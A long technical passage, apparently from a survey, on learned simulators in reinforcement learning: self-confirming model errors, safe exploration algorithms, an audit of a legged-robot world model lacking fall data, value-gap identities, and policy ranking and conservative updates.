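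A further experiment gave both methods a million steps in the environment. The standard simulator learned from data collected by a reward-seeking agent, and the new one from data collected by an error-seeking policy. The researchers then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each simulator. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, while those trained with the standard method failed on three. This fits the self-confirming account well, since a reward-seeking agent stops visiting places that a new policy will pass through as it improves. The two methods again differed in both their data and their loss.

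Allowing newly sampled data too much weight increased the simulator's error on a hopping task. In sensitive situations, the error was 0.077 when these data could count for at most 3 times their normal weight, and 0.119 when the limit was 10 times. Results also varied more between runs with the higher limit. The standard simulator's error was 0.140.

The largest practical obstacle is access to the environment. In the tests of prediction error, the algorithm could pick any state and action and observe what followed. This was easy because the "real" environment was itself a physics program, but nobody can place a physical robot in the middle of a fall. In the experiment with a million steps, a policy had to travel to the places where the simulator was wrong, which is more realistic, but the policy must still be allowed to go there. The critic also needs this access because it learns by comparing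 predictions with real next states, so it can only extrapolate about a bridge that nobody has crossed.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

These methods all try to save capacity by modelling only what decisions depend on. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this saving has a limit, because an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers didn't give it one. An outsider can recover that model from the agent's policy.

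The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent sees the full state, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, and it can also accept a choice between such sequences.
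- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The recovered model's error then satisfies

$$\big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, one could ask the robot to cross the bridge 100 times and meet ice either on at most 20 crossings or on more than 20, and to show by its first action which goal it is attempting. A competent robot attempts the more likely one. By varying the threshold of 20 and seeing where the robot switches goals, the questioner can work out the probability of ice that its policy implies. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, the recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even when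 the agents were much less competent than the proof assumes.

Suppose $n$ is 51, $\delta$ is 0.1, and crossing the bridge succeeds 90% of the time. The robot's implied estimate must then be within about 0.06 of the true probability. A robot that behaved as if crossing worked only 20% of the time would violate the bound, so there must be some goal at which it does much worse than it could. In this sense, general competence rules out large errors about common transitions.

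The theorem is consistent with the case for value equivalence. Each new goal adds a requirement for the model, much as each new policy or function did, and the theorem's goals can concern any feature of the state. An agent that had to handle all of them would have to model even the colour of the railing, if it ever changed. A designer who wants a smaller model therefore has to accept an agent that can handle fewer goals.

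The theorem also doesn't rule out a blind spot in the corridor robot, which is good at only one task, because it requires competence at goals that involve crossing the bridge. A long record of successful corridor deliveries is no evidence of that competence, so anyone who wants to use the theorem to rule out a blind spot has to test the agent on the actions it has been avoiding. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even an optimal policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

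The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If the robot has a 1% chance of dropping its parcel on the bridge, the same values of $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of about 2 percentage points, so a robot that treated the risk as zero would still satisfy the bound. The bound guarantees an estimate within a tenth of the true risk only if the robot is competent at goals about 22,000 steps long. The theorem covers only transitions, so it applies to a mistaken belief about the reward for crossing the bridge only if the reward is part of the state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply where one wrong step can destroy the robot.

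## Safety limits on exploration and the hazards left unmodelled

If one wrong step can destroy a robot, its designers will usually forbid that step. Suppose they program the delivery robot never to cross the bridge, whatever its model predicts. Without this rule, a false estimate for the bridge could last only if it was below the corridor's 6. Under the rule, an estimate of 12 lasts just as an estimate of 4 does. An exploration bonus doesn't help, because the rule blocks the only trip that could provide data to correct the estimate.

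The policy is now optimal in the model only among the policies that the rule permits. If $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ stands for that set, the first condition for a self-confirming pair becomes

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; \hat V^{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for all } \pi' \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}$$

The proof that a lasting, costly error must be pessimistic requires this inequality to hold for every policy. Under safety limits, it is no longer guaranteed to hold for forbidden policies, so the model can permanently overvalue them by any amount.

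The rule can therefore hide two kinds of mistake. The designers may have wrongly thought the bridge dangerous, in which case the robot gives up 4 in reward on every trip. Or the bridge may be dangerous while the world model predicts an ordinary crossing with a reward of 12. This optimistic error doesn't reduce the robot's reward while the rule is in force, but it can do great harm if somebody relaxes the rule or uses the simulator to train another robot.

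### Growing a safe set outwards

Safe-exploration algorithms are less crude than a total ban because they let the agent extend the permitted area as evidence comes in. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the first of a large family of these algorithms. SafeOpt searches for the best of a finite set of options, such as stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, and allows no failures, meaning it must never try an option whose result falls below a safety threshold $h$ (*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, 2021).

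The designers have to supply a *safe seed*, a set of options they already know to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how fast the result can change. Two options a distance $d$ apart can then differ by at most $Ld$. If the algorithm knows the result $f(x')$ of one option to within $\epsilon$, it can certify another option $x$ as safe when

$$f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \;\ge\; h$$

SafeOpt repeats four steps.

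1. It calculates, for each option, a range that very probably contains the true result.
2. It uses the lower ends of these ranges and the limit $L$ to certify new options.
3. Among the certified options, it finds those that might be the best, and those that would certify something new if their results turned out to be at the top of their ranges.
4. It tries whichever of these options has the widest range.

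Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never tries an unsafe option and finds nearly the best option it can reach from the seed. They also show that an algorithm that can learn results only to within $\epsilon$ can never certify an option outside the set reached by applying the formula repeatedly. No safe algorithm can therefore be sure of finding the best option overall.

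The bridge example shows how the growth stops. Suppose the bridge is marked at every metre from 0 to 10, and the robot may stand only where the deck can carry at least 50 kg. The robot measures the deck's strength exactly wherever it stands, and its designers assume that the strength changes by at most 10 kg per metre.

| Mark where the robot measures | Strength there | Farthest mark it can certify |
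|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 kg | 3 |
| 3 | 70 kg | 5 |
| 5 | 62 kg | 6 |
| 6 | 58 kg | 6 |

As far as the robot can tell, mark 7 might carry only 48 kg, so it stops at mark 6. In fact marks 7 to 10 all carry 55 kg and the whole bridge is safe. Measuring again at mark 6 wouldn't help, because the robot already knows the strength there.

SafeOpt can switch from any option to any other, but a robot has to walk, and may walk into a hollow it can't leave. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to decision processes. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each move leads but has to learn which states are safe. It enters a new state only if it can certify it as safe, reach it from the states already permitted, and return through other certified states. They prove that, with high probability, it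 explores everything it can safely reach, up to the accuracy $\epsilon$.

The tests of SafeMDP used height maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the safety threshold was 25°. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater that the rover could not have left. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored safety crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP also left some safe ground near the crater unexplored, because classifying it would have taken more data.

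An agent that explores outwards from a known safe set may never reach safe states on the far side of a danger, however much data it collects. *BOATS* (2024), which uses SafeOpt to control oscillations driven by heat and sound, notes that the algorithm can miss safe regions not connected to its starting set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where the result of a move is uncertain. It keeps a pessimistic set of states already shown to be safe and an optimistic set of states that might prove safe, and it requires a safe return from both. But it too starts from a given safe set and expands outwards.

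### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

In the bridge example, the robot gets stuck because it assumes a limit of 10 kg per metre. A limit of 5 is also true of this bridge and would let the robot get all the way across. But if mark 8 were rotten and carried only 40 kg, a robot using the limit of 5 would still certify it as safe from mark 7, and could be destroyed when it stepped onto it.

SafeOpt's proofs need a further assumption of this kind. The algorithm calculates its ranges with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried options from tried ones and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The designers have to supply a bound $B$ on how irregular the true function is as a whole. Each range then extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations to either side of the prediction, where

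$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $t$ is the number of measurements, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about the function. With $B = 1$, $\gamma_t = 1$, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the range extends about 211 standard deviations each way. Almost nothing could be certified as safe with a range that wide, so in the Mars test Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed for safety at each step separately instead of over the whole run.

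According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), all earlier implementations apparently replaced the proven bound with a rule of thumb, and the true function can fall outside the resulting ranges even in fairly easy tests. The paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on a numerical bound such as $B$. Choosing a very cautious $B$ does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then be unable to explore at all (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024).

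A newer approach is to estimate $B$ from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves that the resulting algorithm is safe under its assumptions. But during safe exploration, the data come from inside the permitted area. A robot that has measured six smooth metres of deck can't learn from them that the eighth metre is rotten. Any estimate must assume that the unexplored part is about as regular as the explored part, and data from the permitted area may never reveal that this assumption is false.

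### A recording without a fall

Hazards can also be missing from the data because the recorded agent performed well. Singh (2026) studied such a case in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, an audit finished in November 2026. The simulator is the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One of its neural networks predicts the robot's next state from the previous 32 states and motor commands. Another predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the episode ends, so its output alone determines when a simulated robot counts as fallen.

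The simulator's developers released a trained version and a recording of 10,000 rows, which covers 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground without a fall. Singh rebuilt the networks, trained them on this recording, and used the resulting simulators to train new walking policies. The policies then had to walk in a separate model that Singh had built with the MuJoCo physics engine. The developers' own policy walked well there, falling in only 1 of 80 episodes.

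Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes, although each had fallen at most once in 512 imagined episodes in its own simulator. Their imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of its physics episodes, but its imagined return was 2.07, so choosing by imagined return would have ruled out the only one of the four policies that could walk.

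The network that predicts falls had no example of a fall to learn from, so it could fit the recording perfectly by predicting "no fall" for every input. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the robot's true history shortly before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

The failed policies are an example of model exploitation. A stumble carried almost no penalty in these simulators, and the policies reached states and issued commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did. The recording also covered few of the training tasks, as only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates used in training were close to any in the recording.

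The missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because Singh also checked eight falls by the released simulator's own policy, and the simulator failed to predict any of them. That policy stayed much closer to the data, though still at 1.9 times the distance of the developers' policy. A simulator that can't predict falls may still be usable if training keeps the policy near familiar movements.

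These optimistic errors lasted because no new data was added to the recording. New data would have corrected them, but each correction could have damaged a physical robot badly enough to need repair.

### What the uncertainty penalty did

A follow-up to the Robotic World Model adds the kind of penalty that offline methods use. Five parts of the network, called heads, each predict the next state, and the system subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh rebuilt this version on the same recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every physics episode. The earlier simulator had left falls out, but in this one every imagined episode ended in a fall by about step 17.

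Part of the problem is the size of the penalty. In the released simulator, disagreement between the heads ranked errors well (correlation 0.90 at 100 steps) but was far too small. It would need to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100 steps to cover 68% of outcomes, as a correct standard deviation would. Multiplying the penalty by a fixed weight can't correct it at both lengths. The heads also share most of their network, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

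### Six million more transitions

Singh next used the physics model to generate 6 million transitions. The developers' policy produced 55% of them, 22 policies from the earlier experiments produced 25%, and very noisy or random movement produced the remaining 20%. Many of the 22 earlier policies fell often, so the new data presumably contained plenty of falls. Half of the episodes used varied physics.

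The simulators trained on these data predicted the physics model well. With longer training, the 6-million simulator was more accurate than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But it now made the opposite mistake, representing safe behaviour as dangerous. When Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the policy fell in 26.6% of imagined episodes, although it almost never falls in the physics model.

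Policies trained in the 6-million simulator didn't walk either. Over 2,000 updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1, because the heads disagreed so much that the penalty, which was meant to keep the policy away from danger, outweighed the reward for walking. Suppose each step earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5. A hundred steps then total −50, while ending the episode immediately scores 0, so the policy learns to end it.

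The experiment is weak evidence on whether broader data help, because the simulators had two design flaws, which Singh acknowledges. Their training loss gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed, and training made only about a tenth of one pass through the data, or a fifth in the longer run. To avoid both flaws, Singh then fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model. After twenty training steps at the original learning rate, it no longer produced policies that walked. All 18 fine-tuned versions predicted better than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, yet 13 produced failing policies. Data from a broader mix of movement did no better than data from walking alone.

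Singh doesn't know why greater accuracy went with worse policies. One possible reason is that short-range accuracy was measured on movements like the developers' own, whereas a policy in training tries many others. Another is that fine-tuning increased the disagreement between the heads, which increased the penalty for walking.

Singh worked alone, with AI assistance and mostly on a 2017 laptop, and no independent group has repeated the results. They cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and both the recording and the tests were simulated. Training was short, and even the best policies in the main comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. The audit is good evidence that a policy can exploit a simulator that has no data on falls, but it can't show how common the problem is or what would fix it.

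### A second agent without the first one's restraint

Singh's new policies were in effect second agents. The developers' policy stayed upright, so the recording contained no falls, but the simulator included only the recorded movements and not the skill that had kept them safe.

A safety rule can get lost in the same way. Suppose the first delivery robot must stay at least a metre away from a canal. Its records show only dry pavement, and a network fitted to them may well predict that the pavement continues across the water. If the route over the canal is shorter, a second robot that trains in this simulator without the rule will learn to take it. The first robot can work for years unharmed by this error, but the second may sink on its first delivery. Testing the second robot in the same simulator would not reveal the error, because the robot would cross the imaginary pavement safely. Wang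 and colleagues argue more generally that a simulator provides little evidence about a policy unless it is sufficiently independent of that policy and covers the conditions the policy will meet.

The records can even contain misleading evidence. Some robots have a safety filter that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one. If the policy steers towards the canal, the filter stops the wheels. If the log stores the command that the policy sent instead of the one that the motors received, the world model will learn that steering towards the canal brings the robot to a gentle halt. That is true while the filter is running, so the robot's data will keep confirming it, but a robot without the filter would drive into the canal. Engineers can avoid this by logging both commands and training the model on the one that the motors received.

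A model can also lose a hazard that is present in its data. Wang and colleagues distinguish the information an agent needs for its task from the information it needs for safety. A model that merges situations, as the robot's did with dry and icy mornings, may keep the task information and lose the safety information. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the model's internal state has lost the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path.

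### Recorded failures

The most direct remedy is to train the simulator on failures as well as successes. *Physical Canvas* does this for a two-armed robot. A separate network first learns from real recordings to detect whether a task is complete, with every frame before completion labelled "not complete". The world model then trains to reproduce the recorded outcome, whether success or failure.

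The researchers compared success rates in the simulator and on the real robot, using nine batches of 20 trials for each of four tasks. Outcome training raised the average correlation between the two from 0.602 to 0.885. The improvement was largest for placing test tubes and moving blocks. The simulator already did well on a Rubik's Cube task and gained almost nothing there.

This is encouraging evidence that failure data make a simulator more accurate about which policies work. But a high correlation doesn't prove that the simulated success rates are right, since a simulator could overstate all of them by the same amount. The recorded failures are also unfinished tasks rather than accidents, and a recording of an arm that hasn't yet put a tube in its rack doesn't show what happens when the arm hits a person.

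Engineers can stage some accidents cheaply, for example by letting a robot fall onto padding while a cable holds part of its weight. The simulator can then learn from real falls, and it needs only enough of them to show which movements lead to a fall. But a staged fall can differ from an accidental one, and nobody will stage a collision with a pedestrian.

### Physics simulators and accident records

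Gravity and contact are programmed into a physics simulator, so engineers can produce as many falls as they want, even if no recording contains one. The details may still be wrong. When Singh replayed recorded motor commands in the MuJoCo model, its predictions were better than assuming no change for the first half second or so, but worse after two seconds. The model may still be good enough to teach a policy to stay upright, even if it can't predict exactly how the robot will land. A physics simulator also includes only the hazards that somebody has put into it, so if the canal is missing from the map, the robot will drive across it in this simulator too.

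Accident records come from the real world and can include hazards that no designer thought of. Serious accidents are rare, so the records are most useful when many operators pool them. Suppose one trip in 100,000 ends in an accident. A robot that makes 20 trips a day would have one about every 14 years, while a fleet of 1,000 such robots would have one about every five days.

Pooling records helps much less with places the robots are forbidden to enter. If the whole fleet obeys the same rule, no robot ever drives into the canal, and a thousand sets of records lack that accident just as one does. Records from before the rule, or from other kinds of robot, may fill the gap if they apply to the current fleet. A log may also end at the moment of impact. The model can then learn what led up to the accident but not how much harm it did, unless somebody adds that by hand.

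### Assuming the worst beyond the boundary

Even without data on a hazard, designers can make the simulator treat unknown territory as dangerous, as MOReL does in offline learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea while the agent is still exploring. Their algorithm samples a finite set of possible environment models and enforces the safety constraints in all of them at once. This approximates planning for the worst possible environment, which would take too much computation to do exactly. They prove that the method is safe with high probability under regularity conditions, and report that it explored safely in simulation and on a physical robot.

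The approach protects the agent only if at least one sampled model contains the hazard. If each model independently has a 20% chance of including the canal, the chance that all of them omit it is about 33% with five models and about 1% with twenty. Neural networks trained on the same dry pavement are not independent, so the real risk could be much higher.

A simpler safeguard for the second robot is for the simulator's supplier to include a record of where its data came from. Any imagined rollout that leaves that area then ends with a large loss. This loss must be large enough to avoid the problem in Singh's 6-million simulator. If the loss from walking can be as much as $c$ per step after penalties, the total discounted loss from walking forever is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss for ending the episode must be greater than that. With $c = 0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.99, it must exceed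 50.

With this safeguard, the second robot stays away from the canal, but it has no more information about the bridge than the first robot had. If the bridge is sound, both robots give up 4 on every trip. That loss is usually acceptable where a mistake could destroy a robot or injure somebody, and safe exploration from the edge of the permitted area may recover part of it.

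## Whether errors off the path matter once the policy is fixed

Suppose the delivery robot's designers decide that it will take the corridor from now on, and they need the simulator only to forecast what the robot will earn. A false prediction about the bridge no longer matters for this purpose, because the robot will never cross the bridge.

### The value gap as a sum of one-step errors

Let $\pi$ be the fixed policy, $V^{\pi}$ its real value and $\hat V^{\pi}$ its value in the model. Each value is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The model's *one-step error* $\delta(s,a)$ is the single-step shortfall that explained why a model undervalues better policies, with next states counted at their values in the model. Subtracting the equation for $\hat V^{\pi}$ from the one for $V^{\pi}$ gives

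$$V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\delta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(V^{\pi}(s') - \hat V^{\pi}(s')\big)\Big]$$

So the gap at one state is the one-step error there plus the discounted gap at the next real state. We can replace that second gap with the same expression, and keep going. What remains is the sum of one-step errors along the real path, a formula that holds for any fixed policy and any model:

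$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give this proof in matrix form. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) has another proof, which uses the real environment for the first $j$ steps and the model afterward, then sums the changes in value as $j$ increases.

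Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the model gets the value of the next state wrong by 10 at a state-action pair that the policy visits 1% of the time. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then off by $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 10 / 0.01$, or about 10. An error of 1,000 at a pair the policy visits 0.01% of the time has the same effect. An error at a pair the policy never visits has no effect on the estimate, however large it is.

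Older results gave no such reassurance. The original simulation lemma, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states it, limits the gap to

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the largest errors in the rewards and the transition probabilities at any pair. With a discount factor of 0.99, exact rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, the limit is 495. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so this limit is useless, and the pair responsible for it may be one that the policy never visits.

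Off-path errors can still affect the forecast indirectly, because $\delta$ contains the model's own values for the next states. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a corridor trip ending in a cellar, which never happens, and assigns the cellar a value 500 lower than the place where the trip actually ends. Every corridor trip then has an error of about 5. The false 1% is an on-path error, which the robot's data contradict, but its effect depends on a value that the robot never tests. Off-path errors have no effect only if the model is exact on the path.

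A mirror version of the identity, from the work on MOPO, weights the errors by where the policy goes in the simulator and uses the next states' values in the real environment. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates it. This version is useful before deployment, when designers can run a policy in the simulator but not in the real environment.

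### An agent test built from one real attempt

Ahmed and Khalil (2026) use this kind of argument in *Memphis* to decide what a simulator should contain. In October 2026 they had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, manage two human workers in Cairo over chat. It had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. The researchers then used the transcripts to build Memphis, a simulated version of the first two shifts. GPT-6.1 Sol also plays the workers, the shops and the city, using a file of facts that contains what the real workers saw, plus randomly drawn values for some things they did not see, such as other shops' stock.

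The identity above assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a city, a technician's answer may depend on a phone call from the day before. Ahmed and Khalil therefore replace the state with the whole history $h_t$ of messages, payments and events. If a trial has $H$ steps and its score lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the expected real and simulated scores differ by at most

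$$R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(h_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the real and the simulated probabilities of what happens next. The average is over the histories that this agent meets in the real environment.

The proof compares the real city and the simulated one running side by side. While the two histories agree, the agent takes the same action in both, and the next events can be matched so that they differ with probability exactly $\varepsilon$. The scores can differ only if the histories separate at some step. The result is an upper bound because it assumes that any separation could change the score by the full $R_{\max}$.

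The limit is loose. A trial with Sol as the agent took 137 to 255 calls to the simulator. If we count 200 calls as 200 steps, an average error of 1% per step gives a limit of twice the maximum score. To keep the limit to a tenth of the maximum, the average error would have to be 0.05%. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors and say the limit gives no numerical guarantee.

Only the situations that an agent reaches count, and this can guide the design of a test. The researchers built theirs from situations that the same language model had already reached. Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial and often repeated its mistakes from Cairo, such as buying too few stands. With a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered an average of 9.2. Part of the resemblance to Cairo comes from the design, since an agent that makes the same choices meets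 the same obstacles. The researchers had only one real attempt to compare against, so they can't tell whether an agent that does well in Memphis would also do well in Cairo.

The argument is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5 in Memphis. This agent delivered 2.2 lamps without the hint and 4.6 with it, and businesses that the workers had never dealt with appeared more often in its logs. More of its score therefore depends on guessed facts, and none of the researchers' checks measures the error in those guesses. The simulator also contains no shops beyond those in the file, so it may undervalue an agent that would keep searching for stands.

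### Four conditions under which off-path errors matter

The identity is about one policy in one environment, and about what that policy earns on average. Off-path errors become important if any of the following is true:

- A better policy exists, and somebody could still adopt it.
- Somebody uses the simulator to rank or train other policies.
- A disturbance or a change in the environment takes the agent to states it has not visited.
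- A safety claim concerns situations that the policy avoids.

Perhaps none of these is true of a factory arm that repeats one movement behind a fence, if nobody will reuse its simulator. Its engineers can then reasonably ignore off-path errors.

### A better policy and the Lucas critique

The robot's designers may have fixed the policy because no other policy did better in the simulator. If so, their argument that errors off the path don't matter is circular. The model in a self-confirming pair undervalues every better policy, so those errors may be the reason they chose the corridor. The identity shows that the model values the corridor policy correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model values crossing the bridge correctly.

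People can also abandon a policy they should have kept because they believe a false model. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine compare this warning, known as the Lucas critique, with self-confirming equilibrium.

In their example, a peasant can eat his seed corn, for a payoff of 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 unit of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and there is a war half the time. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 on average, so he plants, and the ruler collects an average of 2.5. An econometrician sees in the records that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats his corn, and the ruler collects nothing.

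The ruler has false beliefs about an untried policy, just like the policy maker who wrongly feared that low inflation would cause unemployment. But the ruler tries the new policy and sees revenue collapse, while the policy maker never tries low inflation. So a mistaken belief that prompts a new policy produces evidence against itself, and one that prevents a new policy does not. (Michael Woodford has argued that Lucas's critique already covered both cases. Lucas told Fudenberg and Levine that he was not concerned with the distinction at the time.)

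The first kind of mistake isn't always less harmful, though. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a decision maker who knows that the old policy yields 0, while each trial of the new one yields 1 or −1. She correctly weighs the value of experimenting. The table gives the discounted share of time she spends on the better policy. In each row, her expectation of the new policy's payoff has the wrong sign.

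| Size of the average she expects | Size of the true average | Discount factor | She wrongly expects a gain | She wrongly expects a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

If she is impatient and expects a loss, she never tries the new policy. If she is patient and expects only a small loss, she tries it and usually does better than if she had wrongly expected a gain, because the new policy really is better and she earns more while she learns. When she wrongly expects a gain, she loses money in most of the trials it takes her to learn the truth. Even when she is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, she never experiments if she expects a loss of 0.5.

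Small experiments can also mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, and the first gets nothing. An agency that has seen only such cases concludes that monopolies are necessary. It has no data on what happens when both countries stop at once. The investor would then stay in both, and total welfare in each country would rise from 3 to 4.

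### Ranking and training other policies

A simulator can be wrong about every policy and still rank them correctly. If the robot's model undervalued every delivery by 1, it would undervalue always taking the corridor and always crossing the bridge by the same amount, and the errors would cancel when the two policies were compared. Ariq and Ahmad show that the error in a predicted difference between two policies is the difference between their occupancy-weighted errors. The bridge robot's errors don't cancel, because they are zero on one route and large on the other.

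They tested this on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, with 45 policies for each. The learned model ranked about 98% of pairs correctly on the first task and 90% on the second. On the walking task, it ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. This fits the idea that related policies visit similar states and share the model's errors. But on the cheetah task, errors cancelled slightly less for policies from the same run.

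The model ranked policies well, but training in it made them worse on average. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten existing policies per task for another 500 steps inside the frozen model. Real returns dropped by an average of 22 on the cheetah task and 29 on the walking task, where the best original policies had earned 116 and 171. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so this was not the usual case of a policy exploiting a large overestimate. In the ANYmal D audit, by contrast, new policies did well in simulators with no data on falls, then fell in every physics test.

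### Keeping new policies close to the data

One way to train in a simulator is to change the policy only a little at a time. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that almost never enters a certain region. The model gives one state there a reward of 20, but its real reward is negative. The agent has so little data from the region that this error hardly affects the training loss. The best policy in the model goes straight to that state, and does worse in reality than the policy it replaced.

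Their remedy compares the new policy's action probabilities with the old one's. Each probability may change only by a factor between $2-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is between 1 and 2, and an action with zero probability must stay at zero. Let $\rho$ be the largest factor by which any probability rises. If $\rho$ stays below $1/\gamma$, and the learned model is smooth enough, the new policy's real and simulated returns differ by at most

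$$N\,\frac{L_R/\gamma + K L_P}{1/\rho - \gamma}$$

where $N$ is the old policy's average episode length, $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average reward and transition errors on the old policy's data, and $K$ depends on the smoothness of the model. The limit on $\rho$ is needed because small changes multiply. Over $t$ steps, a path can become up to $\rho^t$ times as likely, while discounting reduces its weight by $\gamma^t$. If $\rho\gamma$ is below 1, discounting wins.

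The guarantee protects the agent from suddenly moving into situations where the simulator is wrong, because the old data still cover what the new policy does. The bound can be loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\rho = 1.005$, episodes of 100 steps, an average reward error of 0.01 and perfect transitions, it is about 200, which is twice the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

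The method also rules out large improvements that require a sudden change in the policy. With the same discount factor, no probability can rise by more than about 1% of its current value per update. A robot that crosses the bridge on 1% of its trips would need almost 400 updates to reach 50%. A robot that never crosses could not start, even if its model predicted the bridge's true reward. Delgrange and colleagues prove that repeating these updates leads to the best policy, but the starting policy must give every action some probability, and the proof uses the true advantage of each action.

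In practice, their algorithm only discourages large changes, using the clipped objective of PPO, a standard training method. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it did better overall than both PPO alone and PPO with the same model losses added in the ordinary way. But the policy in that comparison learned from real play, and the model mainly helped it interpret the screen. When the researchers trained the policy on imagined play instead, it learned something in several games, but its median score was lower than those of both other methods. The Atari results are therefore better evidence for careful updates than for training inside a learned simulator.

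### Disturbances and changed environments

A fixed policy also specifies actions for states the robot has never visited. Suppose workers close the corridor for repairs. The model predicts 5 for a tunnel and 4 for the bridge, so training has set the policy to take the tunnel. In fact the tunnel is flooded and yields −20, while the bridge yields 10. Both errors had zero weight while the corridor was open. A robot that was still learning would switch to the bridge after one trip through the tunnel, if it survived, whereas one with a frozen policy would enter the tunnel every day until the repairs were finished.

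The identity already includes errors about events that occur in normal operation. If the corridor closes on one trip in a hundred, for example, the detour is on-path. Errors off the path can matter when a change alters the occupancies themselves, such as a new wall, a heavier load or a shove from a passer-by. Dann and colleagues make a similar point about simulators that match only the value of the best policy. Such a simulator can have arbitrary values for every other action, so it is no help if a small change in the environment makes one of those actions the best.

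### Safety claims about situations the policy avoids

Engineers often need to know what would happen if something went wrong. Suppose they claim that the robot will stop if it reaches the edge of the canal. The robot never goes there under the fixed policy, so a simulator could forecast its earnings exactly and still be wrong about whether it can brake on wet stone. If a faulty sensor or a mistyped address then sent the robot to the canal, it could end up in the water.

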